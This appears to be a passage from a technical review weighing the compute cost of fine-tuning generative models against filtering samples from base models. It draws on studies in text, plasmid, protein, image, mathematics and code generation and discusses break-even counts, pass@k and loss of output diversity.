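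| Acceptance rate after training | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Draws used in training | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Draws saved per accepted sample | 432 | 197 |
| Break-even count, samples only | 1,850 | 7,600 |
| Break-even count with gradient steps, at most | 4,900 | 17,000 |

The last row relies on DPG giving failed draws zero weight in the update, which lets the trainer skip them after scoring. A passing draw needs a forward and backward pass through the current model and a forward pass through the base model, which together take as much compute as four more draws. DPG's gradient steps therefore add less compute than those of a method that learns from every rollout. The estimates assume that the acceptance rate during training was never higher than at the end, and that scoring takes little compute.

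These counts are far lower than the molecule count, although training used many more samples. These base models so rarely produced a passing sample that fine-tuning saved hundreds of draws per accepted sample, compared with 1.70 in the molecule test.

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy moderately. For the "amazing" passages, KL(g‖g') was 0.633 nats after training, and the acceptance rate of 0.416 adds 0.88 (−ln 0.416), for a total of 1.51. Before training, the total was about 6.1 nats, all from the low acceptance rate. A user who accepts an error of about 0.6 nats therefore gets 180 times as many usable samples per draw.

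The researchers estimated that error from about a million base-model draws, more than the 800,000 they used for training. About 2,300 of the million draws were accepted, and these passages followed g exactly. Anyone who needed fewer passages than that could have used them and skipped the fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning, taking all the training draws from the base model. It raised the acceptance rate, but its progress levelled off, and DPG came closer to g with the same number of draws. That comparison doesn't count the accepted samples from the base model, which the user can keep. On the "amazing" task, 800,000 draws yield about 1,840 accepted samples, and one round of training on these takes only about as much compute as 5,500 draws. For a user who already has that many samples and wants more, even a modest rise in the acceptance rate would quickly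 save more compute than the training used.

If the remaining error is too large, quasi-rejection sampling can reduce it by discarding some of the passing outputs that the fine-tuned model produces too often. Kim and colleagues tried this with a deliberately poor proposal, whose accepted samples had a divergence of about 2 nats. They measured the error only by comparing where "amazing" appeared in the text, which gives a lower bound. Halving this measure took 1.36 times as many draws, and reducing it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. A rough correction therefore needs few extra draws, but a precise one could use up many of the draws that fine-tuning saved.

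### Prompting as a cheaper alternative

A language model may pass the threshold more often if the user asks it to. For the "amazing" task, Kim and colleagues put an instruction before the text, such as a request that the next sentence contain the word. For the stories, they announced a happy ending. This raised the acceptance rate, though by less for GPT-2 than for the larger Gemma-2B. Because prompting requires no training, C_train is zero and the savings in draws begin with the first sample.

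However, the outputs were much more alike. The researchers measured how many word sequences the samples in a set shared and how similar the samples were in meaning, so higher numbers mean less variety.

| Accepted samples from | "Amazing": shared five-word sequences | "Amazing": similarity of meaning | Happy endings: shared five-word sequences | Happy endings: similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
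| Base model | 0.032 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Model fine-tuned with DPG | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Prompted model | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The prompted passages also tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, while the base model's accepted passages used it almost anywhere. The prompted stories became cheerful too early, often before the gloomy situation had developed. All these samples passed the check, so the acceptance rate doesn't reflect the problem.

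Prompting worked better as preparation for training. Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 samples with the prompt, fine-tuned the model on those that passed, and then used the rest of the budget for DPG without the prompt. The fine-tuning gave DPG plenty of passing samples early on, and DPG's weights then moved the model back towards g. On the "amazing" task, the resulting model had a higher acceptance rate and was closer to g than every version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

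If prompted outputs are acceptable, p in the break-even formula should be the prompted model's acceptance rate. Suppose a prompt raises the rate on the "amazing" task from 0.0023 to 0.1. With the same 800,000 training draws and the same final rate, the break-even count rises from 1,850 to about 105,000. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with an unprompted one can therefore make training look far more worthwhile than it is.

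### Choosing a method

The table below assumes that training, including gradient steps, takes as much compute as a million draws and raises the acceptance rate to 0.5. A million draws is enough for about 250,000 rollouts at four draws each, which is the same order of magnitude as the language-model runs above. The break-even count is proportional to the compute used for training and, when p is small, roughly proportional to p.

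Training is also harder when p is very small, so the low break-even counts in those rows are optimistic. Setlur and colleagues used rejection sampling to find one correct solution to each of a set of problems that their base model almost never solved. They then trained the model to continue from parts of those solutions as well as to start from the problem alone. This reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with half the compute, including the initial rejection sampling.

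If every sample must pass, the user has to keep the filter and score the fine-tuned model's outputs, which costs (G + S)/p' per accepted sample. If some failures are acceptable, the user can take the outputs unscored for G each, which saves a lot when scoring requires a long simulation. In every row, samples that must follow g exactly should come from the base model or from another proposal with an exact correction.

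| Base acceptance rate | Samples wanted | If every sample must pass | If some failures are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Fewer than 750,000 | Filter the base model | Filter the base model, or take the best of a few draws |
| 0.3 | More than 750,000 | Fine-tune, then filter | Fine-tune, and filter only if scoring is quick |
| 0.01 | Fewer than 10,000 | Filter the base model, or a prompted one if variety matters little | Take the best of a fixed number of draws |
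| 0.01 | More than 10,000 | Fine-tune, then filter | Fine-tune, and filter only if scoring is quick |
| 0.0001 | Fewer than 100 | Filter the base model, with a cap on draws | Take the best of a fixed number of draws |
| 0.0001 | More than 100 | Start from prompted or previously accepted samples, fine-tune, then filter | The same, with the filter optional |
| No passes in the pilot | Any number | Look for a graded reward or a passing example before training | Lower the threshold |

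## Direct comparisons in DNA, protein and other design tasks

The break-even count depends on the acceptance rates before and after training, so it is only as reliable as the measurements of those rates. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared repeated sampling from a base model with a fine-tuned version of that model. On some tasks, a few extra draws were enough for the base model to match the fine-tuned one, but on others 64 draws were not.

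### The plasmid study

Thiel and colleagues compared three versions of PlasmidGPT: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 real plasmids, and a version trained with GRPO directly from the base model. Each version generated 500 continuations of each of eight prompts, 4,000 sequences in all. The prompts ranged from a three-letter start codon to a 917-letter cassette containing the gene for green fluorescent protein (GFP).

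The GRPO reward and the final quality control checked for similar features with different software. The reward came from a fast annotation program and gave partial credit, including a bonus for gene parts in the right order. Quality control used separate alignment and resistance-gene programs with strict matching rules, so a model that had only learned to exploit quirks of the reward program would probably have failed quality control.

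The pass rates were 4.3% for the base model, 11.0% for the supervised version and 71.6% for the reinforcement-learning (RL) version. The researchers then drew K candidates at a time from new pools of 1,250 sequences per prompt and counted how often at least one passed.

| Model and sampling temperature | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.5% | 38.8% | 54.5% |
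| Supervised, 1.0 | 9.8% | 36.3% | 76.3% | 99.3% |
| RL, 1.0 | 71.6% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| RL, 1.15 | 76.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

A higher temperature makes the sampler choose unlikely tokens more often. One draw from the RL model at its best temperature was about as good as 16 from the supervised model. Even 64 draws from the base model were not as good as one from the RL model.

### Why 64 draws from the base model were not enough

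If every prompt had an acceptance rate of 4.3%, 64 draws would produce at least one accepted sample 94% of the time. The actual figure is 54.5% because acceptance rates vary so much between prompts.

| Prompt | Length | Base | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start codon | 3 | 1.0% | 13.6% | 88.4% |
| Random letters | 10 | 6.0% | 14.4% | 85.0% |
| Random letters | 25 | 1.0% | 15.4% | 71.0% |
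| Part of the p15A origin | 100 | 7.4% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| Part of the pUC19 origin | 100 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 14.4% |
| Kanamycin-resistance cassette | 300 | 12.2% | 7.2% | 80.2% |
| CMV enhancer | 300 | 0.0% | 15.8% | 96.6% |
| GFP cassette | 917 | 6.6% | 6.8% | 55.0% |

Averaging 1 − (1−p)ᴷ over the prompts gives predicted success rates of 15%, 40% and 61% for 4, 16 and 64 draws. The first two nearly match the reported figures. The third is somewhat high, but it depends heavily on the two prompts at 1.0%, which each had only about five passes in 500. If their true rate were 0.4%, the prediction would be 55%.

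The base model had no passes in 500 draws on each of two prompts. If it can never pass them, its average can't exceed 75% however many draws it gets, and it would need about 200 draws per prompt to match the 71.6% that the RL model reaches with one. But 500 failures show only that the pass rate on each prompt is probably below 0.6%, not that it is zero.

The choice of prompts therefore matters a lot. A user who needs a plasmid with the CMV enhancer has a strong reason to prefer the RL model. Someone who would accept any valid plasmid could give the base model the kanamycin prompt every time. One draw in eight would pass, so 64 draws would almost always include a success.

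The RL model did poorly only on the pUC19 prompt, where 82% of its sequences failed the check for long repeats. This happened because the prompt is a 100-letter fragment of a replication origin, and the model usually went on to write a complete copy of the same origin, which repeated the fragment.

### Whether the model learned more than filtering

Thiel and colleagues conclude from the table of repeated draws that RL produced a "genuine distributional shift" and not just the effect of filtering. The table can't support this conclusion, because a model that had perfectly learned the accepted distribution, g, would also beat the base model at any K while producing only designs that filtering would have kept. The base model's low score at 64 draws shows that filtering takes many draws, but not that RL found different designs.

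The per-prompt rates are more informative. With a pass-or-fail reward, ideal KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor, e^(1/α), on every prompt. In this study the odds rose by a factor of about 17 on the GFP prompt and about 750 on the start-codon prompt. Sampling error in the low base rates is far too small to explain this difference, so RL did something other than uniformly favour designs that pass quality control. This doesn't show that the designs are new, because the training reward was graded and the training prompts were different.

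The researchers also found that RL brought the sequences closer to real plasmids in ways the reward didn't measure, including the frequency of each three-letter stretch of DNA and how stably the DNA folds. But 63% of the base model's outputs were fragments shorter than 1,000 letters, which a filter would discard. When the researchers compared 1,000-letter windows, the base model's three-letter frequencies were as close to those of real plasmids as the RL model's. Most of the improvement in folding disappeared when they left out sequences under 500 letters.

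All 2,863 of the RL model's passing sequences had an intact replication origin from one family, ColE1. This family dominates the pretraining data, and the researchers think RL amplified an existing preference. Filtering the base model's output might produce the same narrowness, or it might keep designs with other origins that RL has lost. Comparing the origins in both models' passing designs would test this directly, but the study reports them only for the RL model.

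### Distinct designs per unit of compute

The study measures diversity by splitting each sequence into overlapping 21-letter stretches. The distance between two sequences is the share of all their distinct stretches that occur in only one of them. The average distance over all pairs was 0.960 for the base model, 0.921 for the supervised model and 0.596 for the RL model, compared with 0.848 for a set of real plasmids. The base model's high diversity is of little value because most of its outputs were invalid.

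Pooling the prompts hides how similar the RL model's answers are to each other within a single prompt. The median distance between answers to the same prompt was 0.13, and five of the eight prompts fell between 0.08 and 0.13. Two 6,500-letter plasmids at a distance of 0.13 might differ by 22 scattered letters, or by one replaced stretch of about 450. Whether they count as two designs depends on what they will be used for. A replaced stretch could be a different gene, but scattered changes might make no practical difference.

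The number of draws is also an imperfect measure of compute. The base model's sequences were much shorter on average, mainly because so many stopped early. If compute is proportional to sequence length, a base-model draw uses less than a third as much as an RL draw.

| | Base | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing designs in 4,000 draws | 172 | 440 | 2,863 |
| Average length (letters) | 1,949 | 5,441 | 6,517 |
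| Letters generated per passing design | 45,300 | 49,500 | 9,100 |
| Passing designs per million letters | 22 | 20 | 110 |

By this measure, the RL model is 5 times as efficient as the base model, not 17 times, and supervised fine-tuning saves nothing. The table leaves out training compute, and the study gives no total for it. Counting draws alone, RL saves about 22 draws per passing design, so if training used as much compute as a million draws, it would break even at about 46,000 passing designs.

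If all the base model's passing designs are distinct, the RL model yields more distinct designs per letter only when more than about one in five of its passing designs is distinct. That share falls as the run gets longer. Suppose the RL model can produce V different designs, all equally often. After A passing samples, the expected number of different designs is

$$V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{A}\right].$$

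With an invented value of V = 50, the RL model produces nearly all of its designs within two million letters and then only repeats them. The base model, at 22 new designs per million letters, overtakes it at about 2.3 million letters. A single diversity score can't show where this happens, so a user has to group the passing designs by similarity, count the groups, and repeat the count at several letter budgets.

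Molecule designers already use a measure of this kind. *Evolutionary One-Step Generators* (2026) reports the number of distinct valid molecules per unit of estimated neural-network computation. The estimate includes every network evaluation needed for a proposal but excludes the chemistry software. The paper distinguishes this measure from uniqueness, the share of valid molecules that are distinct, which can be high even for a model that rarely produces a valid molecule.

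Changing the reward in RL can also raise the pass rate while reducing variety. Thiel and colleagues found that, at a sampling temperature of 0.95, removing the penalty for repeats raised the pass rate from 66.9% to 72.2% but lowered the diversity score from 0.578 to 0.394. At 1.15, keeping the penalty gave the higher pass rate, 78.3% against 75.2%, so a comparison at only one temperature could have favored either reward.

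### A protein task where the base model overtakes

Lost variety can make a fine-tuned model worse than its base model when both get several draws. *From Supervision to Exploration* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared base and RL-trained protein models on four tasks. In one task, the models changed up to four positions in PhoQ, a bacterial signalling protein, to improve its measured fitness. The RL model was ahead with one or two draws per starting sequence, but the base model led by the fourth draw and was still ahead at 128.

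With 32 draws for each of 400 starting sequences, the base model succeeded on 360 and the RL model on 268. The RL model succeeded on 8 that the base model had missed, but failed on 100 that the base model had solved. When a fine-tuned model has settled on a few kinds of answer, further draws mostly repeat them, so if those answers fail for a starting sequence, more draws are unlikely to help.

The ranking also depends on the threshold. The RL model had the higher average fitness, and its best variant scored 133, while the base model's best scored 70. A user who needed a score of 100 would have found no suitable variant among the base model's samples.

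On another task, designing a sequence that folds into a given structure, the RL model led at every number of draws tested. The paper's table lists 9 targets gained and 21 lost but gives the ratio of gains to losses as 2.33, which is 21 divided by 9, so the two counts may have been swapped.

### Giving the baseline more samples

Xiong, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *ProteinGuide*, took more care than most to match compute. Their method leaves the generator's weights alone and steers it with a second model that predicts whether a protein will have the wanted property, y. Each time the generator fills in an amino acid x, the method reweights its options by

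$$P(x\mid \text{rest},y)\ \propto\ P(x\mid \text{rest})\,P(y\mid x,\text{rest}).$$

If y means "reaches the threshold" and the predictor is exact, this samples from the accepted distribution without discarding anything. In practice the predictor is imperfect, and several experiments used a guidance strength of 10 or 100 instead of the exact rule's 1.

Each method had the same running time and was judged by its best samples. In three tasks with the protein model ESM3, guidance took about as long as ordinary sampling, but the unguided and fine-tuned models were still allowed twice as many samples before filtering. Guidance had the highest success rate on all three proteins.

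A better starting point might have helped the baseline more than the extra samples did. ESM3 covers all kinds of proteins, and the researchers had it generate each sequence from scratch, so most unguided samples had little chance of belonging to the right family. The guided method used a second predictor to steer sequences towards that family. The researchers acknowledge that giving ESM3 part of the natural protein would have made the task much easier. Users of rejection sampling could also do this.

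The clearest figures come from an attempt to make PbrR, a lead-sensing protein, respond more strongly to lead and less strongly to zinc. In the same running time, the researchers drew 1,000 unguided samples, 500 from a fine-tuned model and 100 with guidance, then scored the top 100 from each group. Of the 100 filtered from the unguided samples, 16% met both targets, compared with 75% of the guided samples. The fine-tuned model's samples stayed close to its training examples and did not reach the target region.

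The filter has to keep one unguided sample in ten to produce the required 100 designs, which limits how strict it can be. Someone who needed only ten designs could keep the top 1%, which might have a higher success rate if the predictor ranks samples well. The fine-tuning baseline was also a weak test of reward-based training, because it only continued ordinary training on the best of the known variants.

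Results were mixed when the aim was to produce more proteins like those in the training data. Guidance had the highest success rate on all eight small proteins that the researchers tried to make more stable, while fine-tuning helped with only some. But for ten common classes of enzyme, fine-tuning and guidance had similar success rates, and filtering 210 unguided samples per class produced no successes. The fine-tuned models had no extra samples here, but the matched budget didn't include the time spent training a separate model for each class.

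The researchers also used guidance to design an enzyme that edits DNA, and tested the designs in bacteria. Average activity, on a logarithmic scale, rose from −0.28 in an unguided first round to 0.66 in a guided second round. The second round didn't include unguided designs filtered with the same predictor, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain filtering alone would have achieved.

### How many base images one RL image is worth

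*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) is the most careful comparison of this kind, and it concerns images. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained with GRPO to draw the right objects, counts, colours and positions. It measures the exchange rate, which is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model is as accurate as a single image from the RL-trained model. The main test used 398 new prompts and a plan fixed before any test images were generated.

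An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges passed it. A single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of prompts, and a single image from the RL model for 68.0%. With a selector that always found a correct image when there was one, the exchange rate was 7.5. The practical selector was a vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question per image. With it, the best of 16 base images was correct for 58.8% of prompts, and even 32 images did not match the single RL image.

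The perfect selector corresponds to rejection sampling with the final acceptance test. That is realistic for plasmids, because the user can run the quality-control software on every candidate, but not for tasks where the final judge is a person.

As with the plasmids, the results varied widely between prompts. On prompts that didn't specify a position, three base-model images were enough to match one RL image when people looked through them for a correct one. On prompts such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for 52% of prompts, while a single RL image was correct for 92%.

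Some of these failures occurred because successes were too rare to appear in the sample. With up to 128 images per prompt, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 3 that the RL model didn't. Bhatnagar then drew up to 1,024 images from the base model for each of those 20 prompts, and it solved 10 of them. Without the same follow-up, we can't conclude that the plasmid prompts with no passes in 500 draws are impossible.

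The result also depended on the judge. In the first human evaluation, the best of 16 base-model images was 5.5 percentage points behind a single image from the RL model. On the same images, the gap was 10.8 points with a judge similar to the training reward, while the base model was 0.5 points ahead with a judge similar to the selector.

Best-of-16 took 16.4 times as much computing time per prompt as generating one image with the RL-trained model. The RL training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it would save computing time overall only after about 267,000 prompts. A newer training method reportedly reaches similar benchmark accuracy after 90 hours on faster GPUs, which would lower the break-even point to about 36,000 prompts. Stopping at the first image above a cut-off, instead of always drawing 16, would use less computing time on easy prompts and so raise both break-even points.

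### A checklist for a fair baseline

*Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) includes best-of-n in its comparisons but doesn't consider it a practical baseline for fine-tuning, because it is n times slower. That reasoning leaves out the compute needed for training. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) tests best-of-n more seriously, drawing up to 51,200 candidate proteins within a time limit.

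Anyone running or reading such a comparison can check the following:

1. Use the same acceptance test for both models. It should differ from the training reward, and people should inspect some of the selected outputs when the test is a learned model.
2. Filter both models, as Zhou and colleagues did when they collected 10,000 low-force molecules from each. One draw from a fine-tuned model against many from the base model answers a narrower question.
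3. Tune each model's temperature for the number of draws it will get, using separate prompts. A temperature that suits one draw may give too little variety for 64. The tuning run must also be large enough: at a 4.3% pass rate, the 200 sequences per temperature in the plasmid study contain only about nine passes.
4. Give the base model the best available prompt, including any part of the answer that the user already knows.
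5. Match total compute, including training, failed training runs, scoring and differences in output length. If the models will serve many requests, report the break-even count as well.
6. Report passes and attempts for every prompt. Where there are no passes, keep drawing or give an upper limit on the rate.
7. Count distinct accepted outputs per unit of compute at several budgets, with a rule for what counts as distinct that was fixed before sampling.

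## Direct comparisons on mathematics and code with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the threshold is 1. The acceptance rate p on a problem is then the model's probability of solving it in one attempt. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They usually compare the trained model with repeated sampling from its base model, which is rejection sampling with a cap on the number of draws. These comparisons have led to a dispute over whether training lets a model solve problems its base model can't or only helps it find the same solutions in fewer draws.

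### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, the average probability of at least one success in k draws. The standard method draws a larger number n, counts the correct samples, c, and computes

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the fraction of all groups of k samples, chosen from the n, that contain no correct sample. Each group is a set of k independent draws, so averaging over all the groups gives an unbiased estimate.

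Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k = 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three samples, 56 contain no correct sample, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1−p)³ gives 0.49. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average, because pass@k rises less and less steeply as p increases.

The estimate is noisiest when k equals n, because it is then 1 for a problem with any correct sample and 0 for a problem with none. A model that solves a problem with probability p = 1/256 per sample has a 63% chance of at least one success in 256 samples, so it can solve the problem in one test and miss it in the next.

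### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions over a wide range of k. Most of their mathematics comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another project had trained the RL versions with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024.

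The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a stronger RL-trained model was nearly 30 points ahead at k = 1, and its base model still overtook it at higher k. The same pattern appeared in code generation and in mathematics problems with images.

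Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on another 821 from that set and on MATH500.

| | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
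| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the pass@k curves of the base and RL-trained models barely cross on Omni-MATH and don't cross at all on MATH500. Models trained with five other RL algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on Omni-MATH at k = 256, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model. Most of the drop in pass@256 comes from longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems.

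### Fewer draws or new solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly makes existing solutions easier to find and doesn't give the model new ones. Their most direct evidence is a list of the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among the base model's 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model 20, including one the base model missed.

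They also found that the base model gave the RL-trained model's solutions a high probability, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model across the whole curve. Those solutions came from outside the base model, so the training could add something the base model lacked.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same interpretation on easier problems. It examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random draws, with an average acceptance rate of 23.5%. Much of the gain from short training came from learning the expected answer format, although longer training modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the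 Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Training may mainly save draws, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many it saves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics.

| Test set | GRPO, one draw | Base, one draw | Base, two draws | Base, four draws |
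|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.5% | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6% | 28.5% | 38.5% | 47.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

One draw from the trained model was about as effective as two from the base model. Training used about 1.15 million rollouts, and if each takes as much compute as four draws, training took as much as roughly 4.6 million draws. A user with a checker who allows two base draws per problem uses at most one more draw on each than with the trained model, so training would make up for its compute only after roughly 4.6 million problems or more.

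One trained draw is worth more base-model draws when the base model lacks that specialisation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4% on MATH500 after GRPO. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the base model scored 61.0% with four draws and 82.0% with sixteen, so one trained draw was worth between four and sixteen base-model draws. The comparison also depends on the grader. Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, which raised the base model's scores on every test set. A stricter grader would have made training look more valuable.

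### Guessing and Cover@τ

A checker that compares only final answers also accepts lucky guesses, which become likely with enough draws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. The paper's base model reached a pass@k of 100% on this set with 8,192 draws.

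The proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the model's acceptance rate is at least τ. Equivalently, it is the share of problems that need at most 1/τ draws on average to produce an accepted sample. For example, if one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At τ = 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ is zero and the second's is 50%.

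Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem with acceptance rate p,

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau,$$

and averaging both sides over problems gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

Every value of τ has equal weight at k = 1, but at k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on values below 0.01. Pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and very little on how reliably it solves them.

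Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on variants of those problems. They compared ordinary GRPO with KL-Cov, a method designed to stop the model's outputs from becoming too uniform.

| | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

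On the probability variants, the base model was well ahead at large k, but its advantage held only at very low acceptance rates. Its Cover@τ had already dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a model guessed, though, and Yue and colleagues checked for guessing directly. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems because the model could occasionally answer them without any reasoning, and the curves still looked much the same. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests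 by luck.

Someone who has a checker and can take 100 draws could solve a problem with p = 0.01, and pass@k counts such problems. Cover@0.2 is more useful for someone who will take only five draws.

### How training can put a problem out of reach

Training can raise the average acceptance rate while the model loses the ability to solve some problems. For example, a base model might solve problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after training solve A 95% of the time and never solve B.

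| Draws per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The average acceptance rate has nearly doubled, but no number of draws from the trained model will solve B. (A real language model's probability would be tiny instead of exactly zero, which makes little difference to a user with a limited budget.)

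A user who has kept the base model can still solve both problems, but training has not reduced the number of draws needed. The base model takes 52 draws on average to solve the pair, 2 for A and 50 for B. Trying the trained model three times on each problem, then switching to the base model if those tries fail, takes about 54.

Zhou attributes this loss to training on small groups of samples. At p = 0.02, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, so they give GRPO no training signal for the problem. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights. If these updates make B's rare correct solutions even rarer before training has reinforced them, later groups will almost never contain one. Ideal KL-regularised training couldn't cause this loss, because it raises the acceptance rate on every problem that the base model can sometimes solve.

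Zhou calls the resulting fall in large-k performance "pass@k inversion". To find where it occurs, Zhou divides problems into four groups by the base model's acceptance rate. The rate is above 60% for the easiest group and between 10% and 60% for the next. "Boundary" problems have rates from about 0.2% to 10%, so one accepted sample takes between 10 and 500 draws. The base model effectively can't solve the rest. Across three GRPO runs, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by an average of 39 points.

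To protect these problems, Zhou draws eight samples from the base model for each training problem. If none is correct, training replaces the GRPO update for that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@256 on the boundary problems by about 2 points instead of lowering it. On the Omni-MATH test set, the method scored 29.0% on pass@1 and 73.0% on pass@256, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO.

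The explanation is plausible, but the figures need independent confirmation. Zhou's first GRPO run has scores identical to those of Yue and colleagues' 150-step model at k = 1 and k = 256 on both test sets, although Zhou reports 1,000 training updates. Zhou also counts an average of 654 lost problems in the boundary group but only 201 lost overall, which can't both be true of the same set of problems.

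### Longer training

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two of the harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They explain this as overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, a rough estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can make success more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also reduce the variety of the model's solutions, which hurts performance on other problems.

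To test this, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Unlike GRPO, their method gave each failure a negative reward, so the model could learn by making those failures less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder test sets. However, many of the training problems could already be solved with more attempts. Even when pass@256 on a problem is 99%, all eight attempts fail 87% of the time.

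During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had missed in 256 draws, mostly early on, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The researchers therefore argue that a model whose pass@256 falls may still have learned something new. Sampling noise could produce some of these changes. If a problem has no successes in the first 256 draws and one in the next 256, its acceptance rate may not have changed, because at a constant rate a single success is equally likely to fall in either set. Five successes would all fall in the second set by chance about 3% of the time.

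The paper's final method gives the most weight to problems with no successes and none to those the model solves at least half the time. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four test sets, but its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on each set where both scores are available. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems in a single training run. Stopping training early is a simpler alternative. With a related training method, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

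Much longer runs can keep improving single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers used 136,000 problems from five areas and trained in a series of runs. When progress stalled, they reset the KL penalty so it measured the distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains show that training need not stall early, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether the starting model would have solved the same problems with more draws.

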